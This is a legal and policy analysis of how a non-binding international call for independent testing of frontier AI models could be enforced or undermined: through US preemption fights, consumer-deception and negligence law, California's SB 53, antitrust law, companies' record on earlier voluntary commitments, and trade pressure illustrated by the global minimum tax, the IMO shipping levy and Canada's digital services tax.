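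An executive order directs federal officials but cannot repeal a state's statute. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that Congress expressly overrode state rules on airline prices and routes, but the Justice Department's AI task force has no comparable statute and has to win in court. An internal memo told the task force to argue that state AI laws are illegal, that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, or that existing federal regulations override them (CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*).

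Colorado was the first big target. In April 2026 xAI sued to block a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department joined the case. *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (National Law Review, 2026) sets out their arguments. The department claimed that the law required discrimination, an argument that would not apply to a law requiring safety tests. xAI argued that the law violated free speech by making the company alter its chatbot's answers, and that Colorado was regulating business outside its borders because the law applied to any system that affected even one resident. In May, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a milder replacement, so the federal government helped remove a law it disliked but won no precedent to use against later state laws.

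xAI's argument about business outside Colorado is the one most likely to return if a state adopts the testing rule, since developers sell the same model nationwide. It has become harder to win. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. If California can set conditions for pork from Iowa, it can probably set them for a model trained in Texas.

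The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took a different approach in July 2026, when it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. The statement would not bind courts in any case, since it would only express the agency's opinion.

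Congress could settle the matter by statute but has struggled to agree on one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). In June 2026 two House members, a Republican and a Democrat, published a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting.

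A state testing rule might fall under the ban on new auditing duties, although its defenders could argue that a condition for sale is not an audit. That question may soon be moot, because on 19 November the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a new version that would let state laws stand if they protect people more than the federal law does. A state could then add an independent test to a weaker federal requirement. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. At a panel on 1 December, a Republican legislator from Utah was still attacking the three-year provision, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

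As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the state laws on frontier AI, and the administration's campaign has not yet produced a court ruling that does. The next Congress will be friendlier to the states. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto them, so neither side can easily pass the law it wants.

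Some supporters of state regulation do not want states to handle frontier models. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that on 22 November the National Governors Association asked Congress to preserve state authority over how people use AI. The association would leave risks of national and international scope, which are the risks the Call addresses, to the federal government.

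### When state law interferes with foreign policy

A state law can be invalid because it interferes with the federal government's conduct of foreign affairs, even if Congress has passed no statute on the subject. The US Supreme Court developed this doctrine in *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968). An Oregon resident died and left property to relatives in East Germany. Oregon allowed foreigners to inherit only if their own country gave Americans the same right and would not confiscate the inheritance. State judges therefore had to decide how communist governments treated property, and some condemned those governments in the process. The Court refused to let Oregon apply the law, even though the federal government had said that it did little harm to foreign relations.

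The Supreme Court has not struck down another state law on that ground alone, but lower courts have. In *Movsesian* (2012), the federal appeals court that covers California rejected a state law giving heirs of Armenian genocide victims more time to claim on old insurance policies. The judges reasoned that California's real purpose was to take a position on foreign policy. A legislature that passed an AI law mainly to rebuke the president for not signing the Call would have the same problem.

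*Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) involved a federal statute. Massachusetts had generally barred its agencies from buying from companies that did business in Burma. Three months later, Congress imposed its own, milder sanctions and let the president tighten or lift them. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the state law obstructed the federal one. The state law punished companies that Congress had chosen to leave alone, and it weakened the president's bargaining position because he could no longer offer Burma full access to the American market. The justices did not decide whether the state law would have failed without the federal statute.

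In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the US Supreme Court considered a California law that required insurers to publish details of policies that they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and heirs could make claims. Congress had not acted, but President Clinton had meanwhile made agreements with Germany and other countries to settle such claims through voluntary funds and an international commission. Although the agreements did not mention state laws, the Court held by 5 votes to 4 that California's law conflicted with the president's policy of cooperation.

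*Garamendi* is the most worrying precedent for SB 53, because the California law that failed in that case also required disclosure from companies doing business in the state. But the Supreme Court narrowed the ruling in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had told state courts to carry out an International Court of Justice judgment about Mexican prisoners, and the Court held that his instruction did not bind Texas. It explained that cases like *Garamendi* concerned a narrow practice, long accepted by Congress, of settling claims through agreements with foreign governments.

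The closest legal parallel to a state AI law comes from *United States v. California* (2020). California limits greenhouse gas emissions by making large emitters hold tradable permits, and it agreed with Quebec that companies could use permits from either place. The first Trump administration, which was withdrawing from the Paris climate agreement, sued California over its agreement with Quebec.

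Judge William Shubb, in a federal trial court, ruled for California on every claim. The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties and requires Congress's consent for some other agreements with foreign governments. Shubb held that the link broke neither rule, partly because each side could leave. The administration also argued that California was weakening the president's bargaining position in negotiating a better climate deal. The judge found no clear federal policy that the link contradicted, and no proof that it had more than an incidental effect on foreign relations. The government appealed, but the Biden administration dropped the appeal in 2021, so no higher court has reviewed his reasoning.

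### A state law that adopts the Call

A U.S. state might rely on the Call when passing its own testing rule. If the rule were challenged on foreign-affairs grounds, the outcome would depend mostly on how the legislature had used the Call's text and what the federal government had done by then.

| State law | Closest case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The same test for every developer, with the Call cited among the reasons | *United States v. California* | The law survives |
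| The same test, with findings that condemn the president for refusing the Call | *Movsesian* | The test probably survives, but the findings help the challenger |
| A test for everyone except developers from signatory countries | *Zschernig* | The exemption fails, and perhaps the whole law |
| The same test, after Congress has passed a milder one | *Crosby* | The answer depends on whether Congress lets stricter state laws stand |
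| The same test, after the president has agreed common tests with China | *Garamendi* and *Medellín* | Uncertain |

The United States' refusal to sign does not by itself preempt state law. In *Garamendi* the president had made agreements with other governments, but declining to endorse a declaration creates no agreement. President Trump's remarks against "globalist regulation" are an even weaker basis for preemption, since *Medellín* denied legal force to a formal presidential memorandum. Federal lawyers could cite Executive Order 14365, which presents light regulation as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI. But the order is unlikely to override state law when a president's direct instruction to state courts could not, especially if the state is protecting its own residents from a dangerous product.

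The talks between Washington and Beijing give the administration its best argument. If the two governments were negotiating over how to test advanced models, federal lawyers could say that a different test in California weakened the American position, much as Massachusetts's law on Burma had. The argument is speculative for now, because the talks have produced no agreement on testing and Shubb wanted evidence of a real conflict.

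Trade law and American constitutional law give a drafter conflicting reasons for and against accepting foreign tests. A country that accepts equivalent tests done abroad is in a stronger position at the WTO. But a Californian official who had to decide whether China's government supervises its laboratories honestly would be doing roughly what the Oregon judges did in *Zschernig*. The state can reduce the constitutional risk by assessing each laboratory's methods and results without judging the government that supervises it.

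### Company promises and deception law

A company that signs the Paris Call makes a public statement about its own conduct. In the United States, Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices, which can include false statements that no law required the company to make. The FTC has to show that a statement was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and that it mattered to their decisions, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone.

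The FTC has enforced an international arrangement this way before. From 2000, American companies could receive personal data from the EU by promising to follow a set of European privacy principles called Safe Harbor. Joining was voluntary, but the FTC treated a false claim of membership as deception. In January 2014 it settled with 12 companies, including three American football teams, that had let their certification lapse but still claimed to be members.

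Safe Harbor had a list of members and fairly specific principles, and the US government had negotiated it. The Paris Call has only the list. Most of the Safe Harbor cases also concerned false claims of membership, which are much easier to prove than a failure to live up to a principle. The best basis for an FTC case is probably the developers' unqualified promise to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks. Their promise on independent evaluation is a much worse basis because it is heavily qualified.

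The FTC would also have to show that OpenAI's signature was material, meaning likely to affect customers' choices, and few people subscribe to ChatGPT because OpenAI signed a declaration in Paris. The FTC would have a better case if OpenAI advertised its signature to hospitals or banks that were choosing a supplier. Private citizens cannot sue under the FTC Act, so enforcement depends on the agency, whose present commissioners are trying to limit state AI laws. They may pursue a company that lies about its product, but they are unlikely to prioritize enforcing a text that the president declined to sign.

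States have their own consumer laws and less reason to defer to the president. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practices, and the attorney general has told companies that it applies to AI (AGORA's *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*). In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a Californian sued Nike over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's Supreme Court held that such statements could count as commercial speech even though Nike made them partly in response to critics. Commercial speech gets less constitutional protection than other speech. The parties settled, so no court decided whether the statements were false.

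Several cases now test how far these laws reach in AI. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it misrepresented how safe ChatGPT is, and later asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The judge has not ruled on that request. After the November elections, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop five developers from developing or deploying new models, relying on California's Unfair Competition Law and quoting the companies' warnings that AI could destroy humanity (Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

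The nonprofits' case shows how a company's statements can be used against it without any declaration, though the case is unlikely to succeed. Private plaintiffs under that law must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say that they diverted resources from other work, an argument that California's Supreme Court accepted from a doctors' association in 2023. A judge who agreed would still have to decide whether a court should halt an industry that the legislature has chosen to regulate mainly through disclosure.

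Defendants will also argue that their promises were only aspirations. In a 2017 shareholder case against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's ethics code, a federal appeals court held that the code was inherently aspirational and had not misled investors. Defendants could make the same argument about the Paris Call, much of which reads like an ethics code.

### Evidence of reasonable care

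Someone injured by an AI system may sue its developer for negligence, and must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The usual starting point for new technology is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast when the barges sank in a storm. Radio stations had broadcast warnings, but neither tug had a working receiver, and most tug owners did not yet supply them.

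Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway. He accepted that what an industry usually does is often a fair measure of reasonable care, but wrote that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a new device. Radios were cheap and reliable, and they would have kept the tugs in port. (Strictly, the case concerned whether the tugs were fit for sea, but American lawyers treat it as a leading case on negligence.)

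By the same reasoning, a developer that releases a model without an independent test cannot defend itself just by showing that its competitors did the same. A developer's signature on the Paris Call would help the victim show that the developer knew of the precaution and considered it practicable. The Call might even help against Google or Meta, because their competitors' promises are some evidence of what a careful developer can do. A signature is evidence and does not set the legal standard, so a jury could find that a company took reasonable care despite breaking its promise, or was careless despite keeping it.

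The victim of an AI failure would have to prove much more than the lack of a test. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the missing radio clearly made a difference, since other tugs heard the forecast and took shelter. The AI victim would need to show that an evaluator would probably have found the fault, and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back. Courts also often refuse compensation for purely financial losses, which would exclude many victims of a cyberattack. Negligence law normally applies only after someone has suffered harm, so although it may make developers more careful, it does not keep an untested model off the market.

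### California's ban on false statements

SB 53 fills part of the gap by barring frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, Public.Law). Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they comply with their own frameworks. The ban extends beyond documents the law requires, so it could cover a speech, a blog post or a declaration signed in Paris. The attorney general can enforce it without showing that a customer was misled or that anyone was injured.

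Suppose OpenAI announced it had honoured the Paris Call by having outsiders test whether a new model could help someone make biological weapons, when the outsiders had tested only an earlier version. The attorney general would have a strong case. If OpenAI signed the Call and then arranged no tests, the case would be weak, because a promise is not false just because the company later breaks it. He would have to show that the signature misled people about what OpenAI was doing or intended to do when it signed.

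The statute also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A false statement about smaller harms falls outside the ban. Only the attorney general can sue. The penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

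The ban may also discourage companies from talking about risk. A reader who commented on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that saying nothing becomes the safest policy, since a company can mislead people only if it makes statements. The worry is reasonable but overstated, because large developers must publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. It applies better to voluntary texts, since a cautious lawyer may now advise a company not to sign the next declaration, or to ask for vaguer wording.

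### Joint promises and antitrust law

Competitors who make a promise together also risk being accused of collusion. In September 2026, paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally coordinated to slow AI development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). No court has found that such an agreement existed, but the lawsuit shows why companies are careful about what they promise together.

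A safety motive is a weak defence under US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to bid against one another on price, and argued that competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A court would probably respond the same way if four developers agreed to delay their models until all had passed a test. A foreign government's signature on a non-binding declaration would not protect them, because American courts excuse anticompetitive conduct abroad only when a government compelled it, and such a declaration is not compulsory.

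The Paris Call carries much less antitrust risk than a joint promise to hold back products, because each company promises only to manage its own risks. A common testing method is also usually lawful if companies remain free to decide what to sell. Antitrust law therefore tends to permit the general promises in the Paris Call and to discourage the stricter joint promise that would actually limit deployment. A statute that requires testing avoids this problem because companies can comply without agreeing with one another.

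### How far companies kept earlier promises

In July 2023 seven American companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and transparency. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scores all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments.

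OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over 50%. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The study measured what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero might still protect its weights well. But without disclosure, outsiders cannot tell whether a company is keeping its promise.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check because the companies promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. By December 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frontier safety policies. Some missed the deadline. xAI published only a draft in February 2025, promised a final version within three months and released it in August.

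*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos, 2025) assessed the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The paper calculated that a company could reach 52% just by combining the best practices that others had already adopted. Few companies had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, although the Seoul text called for thresholds.

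A low score does not necessarily mean that a company broke its commitment, because the criteria are stricter than the Seoul text. The researchers work for SaferAI, which campaigns for better risk management, and they graded what the companies wrote without checking whether staff followed it. Together, the studies give fairly good evidence that a public commitment gets companies to publish something, but much weaker evidence that it changes which models they release.

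Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report on the model. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of violating its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right. SB 53 would require a developer in Google's position to publish a summary of its risk assessments no later than the release, and the attorney general could sue if it didn't.

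### Commitments by Chinese companies

Chinese developers have made similar promises, mostly to a Chinese body. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry group with close ties to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by simulating attacks, protect data and be open about what their models can and cannot do. The text overlaps a good deal with the Seoul commitments but lacks the promise to withhold a model whose risks remain too high.

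Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments at the summit, and two other Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later. None of the three appeared in METR's count of companies with published policies. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers in its winter 2025 *AI Safety Index*. Zhipu (now called Z.ai), DeepSeek and Alibaba all got grades in the D range, about the same as Meta and xAI. The highest grade was a C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI. The index relies heavily on published documents, so it may underrate companies that report mainly to their own regulators.

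SB 53 applies to any developer above its thresholds, wherever it is based, so California could in principle sue a Chinese company that misled Californians about catastrophic risk. The state would first have to establish that its courts had authority over the company, and then collect a fine from a business that might have no assets in California. In practice, holding Chinese developers to their public promises is mostly up to the Chinese government, which already has binding rules for AI services and can enforce them whether or not anyone has signed an agreement.

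## How outside powers press others to drop agreed rules

A government can drop a legally sound AI testing rule because a large trading partner makes it too expensive to keep. Since 2025 the United States has campaigned against an agreed minimum tax on multinational companies and an agreed charge on ships' emissions. Both campaigns have run long enough to show what other governments gave up and what they kept. The evidence on AI rules is harder to interpret because governments usually have several reasons for weakening them.

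### The means of pressure

The United States relies mostly on tariffs. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* explains that Section 301 of the US Trade Act allows tariffs and other penalties against foreign practices that are "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burden American commerce. A practice can be unreasonable in this sense without breaking any trade agreement, so a good WTO defence would not protect Australia's testing rule from these penalties.

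Section 301 became more important in 2026, after the US Supreme Court struck down the broad tariffs President Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law. In November the US Trade Representative proposed Section 301 tariffs on 14 economies for excess manufacturing capacity. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) gives a headline rate of up to 15% for the EU, and an alternative of 20% if Washington finds consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory. The alternative rate shows how the United States can hold a penalty in reserve while it negotiates, although these proposals do not concern digital rules.

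The United States also writes conditions into trade deals. In late 2025 Malaysia promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies, and South Korea promised that its online platform rules would not discriminate against them. That December the United States paused a technology agreement with Britain that covered AI, reportedly over food standards and Britain's digital tax.

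Visa bans put pressure on individual officials. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans whom it accused of pushing American platforms to censor speech. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had helped write the EU's digital laws. A regulator who expects to work or travel in the United States later might reasonably worry about a similar ban.

Control over technology may be the strongest means of pressure. In August 2025 Trump threatened to limit exports of American chips to countries with digital taxes or regulations. Other countries also depend on American cloud services. After the United States sanctioned the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in 2025, he reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email account, although Microsoft said it had never cut off services to the court. Washington can also interrupt access to AI models, as its 2026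 restrictions on frontier models showed, though it did not impose them to punish a foreign regulator.

Carrying out these threats would lose American companies sales and work against the administration's aim of having other countries build on American AI. Withholding new models is also a weak threat against a country with a testing rule, because that country has already decided it can wait for them. Cutting off a tested model that its banks and hospitals already use would hurt it much more.

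### The minimum tax

In 2021 about 140 countries agreed on a global tax deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *OECD Global Tax Deal Has No Force In US, Trump Says* (2025). It included a 15% minimum tax on the profits of multinationals with annual revenue above €750 million. The deal was a political statement, not a treaty. No country had to adopt the tax, but any that did had to follow the OECD's model rules, and the others agreed to accept the resulting tax.

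The EU put the rules into a directive in December 2022. By August 2026 more than 60 countries had implemented the tax, according to *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026), published by GGI Global Alliance, a network of business advisers. Few non-binding agreements have become national law so widely or so quickly.

The rules apply to each country separately. Suppose a company earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. Leaving aside an allowance for staff and equipment, it owes another €10 million to bring its tax rate there to 15%. Three taxes determine who may collect that money, and the last column of the table shows how the United States later changed them.

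| Tax | Who collects it | American groups since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic top-up tax | The country where the company earned the profit | Still pay |
| Income inclusion rule | Usually the parent company's home country | Exempt |
| Undertaxed profits rule | Other countries where the group operates | Exempt |

This order gave even tax havens a reason to take part, since another country would collect the €10 million if they didn't. It also affected countries that stayed out. If an American company paid less than 15% on its profits in the United States, Belgium could in principle tax the difference through the company's Belgian subsidiary.

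The Biden administration had supported the OECD global tax deal, but Congress never enacted it. On his first day back in office, Trump declared that the deal had no force or effect in the United States unless Congress adopted it. This changed little in American law, because the deal had never bound the United States. Trump also ordered the Treasury to propose protective measures against foreign taxes that were extraterritorial or fell disproportionately on American companies (*The Organization for Economic Co-Operation and Development (OECD) Global Tax Deal*, Federal Register, 2025). That order was aimed at laws other parliaments had already passed.

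Republicans in Congress then wrote the threat into a large budget bill. Section 899, which critics called the "revenge tax", would have raised American taxes on investors and companies from countries whose taxes the US government considered unfair. Under the version the House passed in May 2025, the rate would have risen by five percentage points a year, up to a maximum of 20 points.

On 28 June 2025 the G7 (2025) announced an understanding that would fully exclude American groups from the income inclusion and undertaxed profits rules, on both domestic and foreign profits. In the same statement, the governments called the removal of Section 899, the clause that carried the American threat, "crucial" to the understanding, which made the link between the pressure and the concession explicit. Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Minimum Tax Pact Shows Vow to Curb Profit Shifting, OECD Says* (2025) described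 a direct exchange in which the administration agreed to ask Congress to drop the clause in return for the exemption.

In January 2026 the wider group of 147 countries and jurisdictions accepted the arrangement. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* presents domestic top-up taxes as a primary way for countries to protect their tax bases. National parliaments then had to write the American exemption into their own laws. Legal 500's *Irish Finance Bill* (2026) describes Ireland's bill, which backdates the exemption to 1 January 2026 but leaves American groups subject to the domestic tax.

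In *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, written for a group that campaigns against tax avoidance, Milin and Georges (2026) consider the result a setback but better than abandoning the tax. They mainly criticize the American system for letting a company pool its foreign profits. In their example, a company earns $100 in each of two countries and pays $20 of tax in one and none in the other. A 15% minimum on the pooled profits adds $10 of tax, while the country-by-country rules would add $15. So far, only the United States has a tax system that qualifies for the arrangement, which the participating governments must review by 2029.

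The exemption has not ended the opposition. In September 2026 Belgium's Constitutional Court let an American business group keep challenging the Belgian undertaxed profits rule, because the rule may still affect Belgian subsidiaries of American companies (Pinner (2026), in *US Group Can Fight Belgian Min. Tax Backstop, Court Says*).

The domestic tax probably survived for two reasons. Dozens of countries had already enacted it and would lose revenue by repealing it. It also applies only to profits earned inside the country, whatever the company's nationality, so the United States had less to object to. The exempted rules, by contrast, let foreign governments tax American companies on profits earned elsewhere.

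A rule about which models companies may sell in Australia resembles the domestic tax. Australia's proposal to require security controls during a model's development, which would usually happen abroad, is more like the rules that the United States avoided. If the United States offered a similar compromise on AI, Australia might keep the test before sale and drop its demands about development.

### The shipping charge

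The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, was trying to agree on legally stronger measures, in the form of amendments to its treaty on pollution from ships. Its Net-Zero Framework would have set two levels of limits on the emissions intensity of ships' fuel. Ships that exceeded the limits would have had to buy "remedial units", and the money would have helped developing countries decarbonise their shipping (Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026)).

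In April 2025, 63 states supported the IMO's Net-Zero Framework, which included a charge on shipping emissions, and a vote to adopt it was due that October. Before the vote, the United States threatened supporters with tariffs and port taxes, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025), and Trump attacked the charge online as a "Green New Scam Tax". WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports that the threats also included sanctions and visa restrictions. On 17 October, members voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year.

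Another reason for the supporters to avoid a narrow win was that states with more than half of the world's registered shipping tonnage can overturn such a vote by objecting in writing. Liberia, which has one of the largest ship registries, was among the opponents.

In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the Net-Zero Framework (National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026)). The request failed at the spring meeting, where researchers at University College London counted 59 states for the framework and 51 for reopening it. Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84* reports that 15 countries had moved towards support since October and two had moved away. By September, observers estimated that at least two-thirds of states favoured a central system for pricing emissions and collecting the money, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions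 Still Divided*.

Despite that support, talks ended on 4 December 2026 without a decision. They produced a three-page outline and plans for more meetings in April and October 2027 (The Maritime Executive, *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027*, 2026). The article cites a Financial Times report that Laura DiBella, who chairs the US Federal Maritime Commission, had threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from supporting states.

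The outline is also weaker than the framework. It replaces the two levels of limits with a single one that would divide later, but gives no date or new targets. It would let a shipowner who misses a target invest in decarbonisation projects instead of paying into a fund. Carbon Brief points out that companies could earn a return after breaching their targets. No charge can begin before 2029.

The State Department said that the United States had prevented a global levy, according to cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026). The department has an interest in claiming credit, and other states were also opposed. Saudi Arabia, which sells oil, was one of them, and an observer also counted Argentina, Panama and Liberia among the opponents in December. But the timing suggests that American threats mattered, because support fell when a binding decision was close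 and the threats were most intense, then recovered in spring when no final vote was due. The comparison is rough, because states were approving a draft in April 2025, voting on a delay in October and stating their positions the following spring.

Regional rules survived the failure of the global one. According to Libnanews' *Maritimer Transport* (2026), the EU's carbon market has since 2024 covered all emissions from voyages between European ports and half of those from voyages between a European port and one outside Europe. The EU can enforce this at its own ports without the IMO's approval. But its shipowners now face stricter rules than many competitors, and Germany's shipowners' association has warned of distorted competition. Such complaints can later weaken a rule even without a foreign threat.

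The United States only had to delay the shipping framework, because it would not take effect until states adopted it. To get the same result on the minimum tax, the United States would have had to persuade dozens of parliaments to repeal their laws. The testing rule would be similarly hard to remove if several signatories of the Call enacted it soon, but much easier to stop if they waited for a global institution to agree on it.

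### Canada's digital services tax

Outside pressure can lead a government to drop a rule even when it is already law and covers only the home market. Canada's digital services tax charged large companies, most of them American, 3% of their revenue from Canadian users. The first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax, and on 29 June Canada announced that it would withdraw the tax.

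The Canadian government linked the decision to the negotiations. EY's *G7 releases statement on Global Minimum Tax (Pillar Two)* reports that Canada stopped collection to make broader trade talks with the United States easier. The talks resumed, but Canada gained very little from the concession. About a month later, Trump raised his tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%.

The tax was also vulnerable to American pressure. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, and it had refused to join the 138 members of the OECD group that agreed in 2023 to hold off on new digital services taxes for another year. Washington could therefore single out Canada, whose tax looked aimed at American companies. This would be harder to do over a testing rule that applied equally to the Canadian developer Cohere and that other governments were also adopting.

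European countries have held out longer. Austria, France, Italy and Spain introduced digital taxes despite repeated American threats, according to Interfax's *Трамп поручил расследовать действия ЕС в отношении технологических компаний США*. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning new ones (Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). EU members negotiate on trade together, so punishing one of them is more costly. Only eight of the twenty governments behind the Call have that protection.

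### American pressure on digital and AI rules

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice-President Vance said that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. In April the US mission to the EU wrote to the European Commission objecting to the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The letter is the most direct documented pressure on a rule like the testing rule. The Commission still published the code in July, including its provisions on independent evaluators.

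Most of the later pressure concerned other digital laws. In July 2026 members of Congress asked Trump to investigate the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, and its Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and other online harms (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). The EU fined Google €890 million the same week. On 24 July Trump announced a Section 301 investigation, promised a "substantial" tariff and said the EU's penalties on American companies would be "entirely reversed". He made the announcement on social media, but only a formal notice from the Trade Representative opens such an investigation.

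None of these disputes concerned the safety of frontier models, but the American objection is usually broader than the rule in dispute. After the shipping talks, the State Department said that the United States would never let international organisations dictate how American companies do business. A minister who presented the testing rule as obeying the Call would invite that response. She would give Washington less to object to if she relied on her own parliament's findings.

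### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Companies were supposed to comply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement, and the European Parliament and member governments agreed to one. Most of the duties now begin in December 2027, and those for AI built into products that already need safety approval begin in August 2028.

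Critics of EU digital policy often present this as surrender to Washington. The EU did face pressure from American technology companies, which lobbied for changes, and the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the Commission had discussed adjusting the Act with the Trump administration.

There were also strong European reasons. Companies were to show compliance using technical standards, but the bodies writing them had missed their 2025 deadline, so companies faced duties without the detailed guidance they had expected. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, which the Commission publicly refused. That September, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who had written an influential report on Europe's economy, called for a pause on the high-risk rules.

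The EU postponed the high-risk duties, which affect a great many European manufacturers, banks and employers. It kept the duties for general-purpose models, which affect American developers most, even though the code that the US mission had opposed belongs to that part of the Act. This choice is probably the best evidence about the cause of the delay. American pressure may have made the Commission more willing to reconsider, but missing standards and European industry explain the result better.

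The testing rule could be delayed in the same way. If Australia set a starting date before it had licensed evaluators or published a test, domestic companies would have a good reason to ask for more time, and a foreign government could simply support their request.

### Chinese pressure

China has the means to do what the United States has done. It imposed heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine in 2020 after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, China blocked exports of chips from the company's Chinese factories. European carmakers began to run short, and the Dutch government suspended its order the following month. Australia and the Netherlands have since signed the Call.

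Neither dispute was about AI safety. When Australia banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025, China's foreign ministry complained that governments were politicising technology. As VOA reported it, China's objection to the San Francisco Declaration criticised exclusive groups and included no threat. These responses were much milder than the American measures, but they don't show that China would accept a rule that kept its models off an important market. Chinese developers often release open-weight models, so they may have less revenue to lose from a sales ban.

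### Whether the 2026 incidents strengthened governments' resolve

Governments sometimes keep a rule under pressure when voters care about it. Since December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms, most of them American, to keep out users under 16, despite complaints from members of the US Congress. This law limits who can be offered a service, and it is probably a better guide to whether Australia would resist pressure than Canada's tax on online advertising. Parents notice if a government abandons a child safety law, while few voters had strong feelings about the tax.

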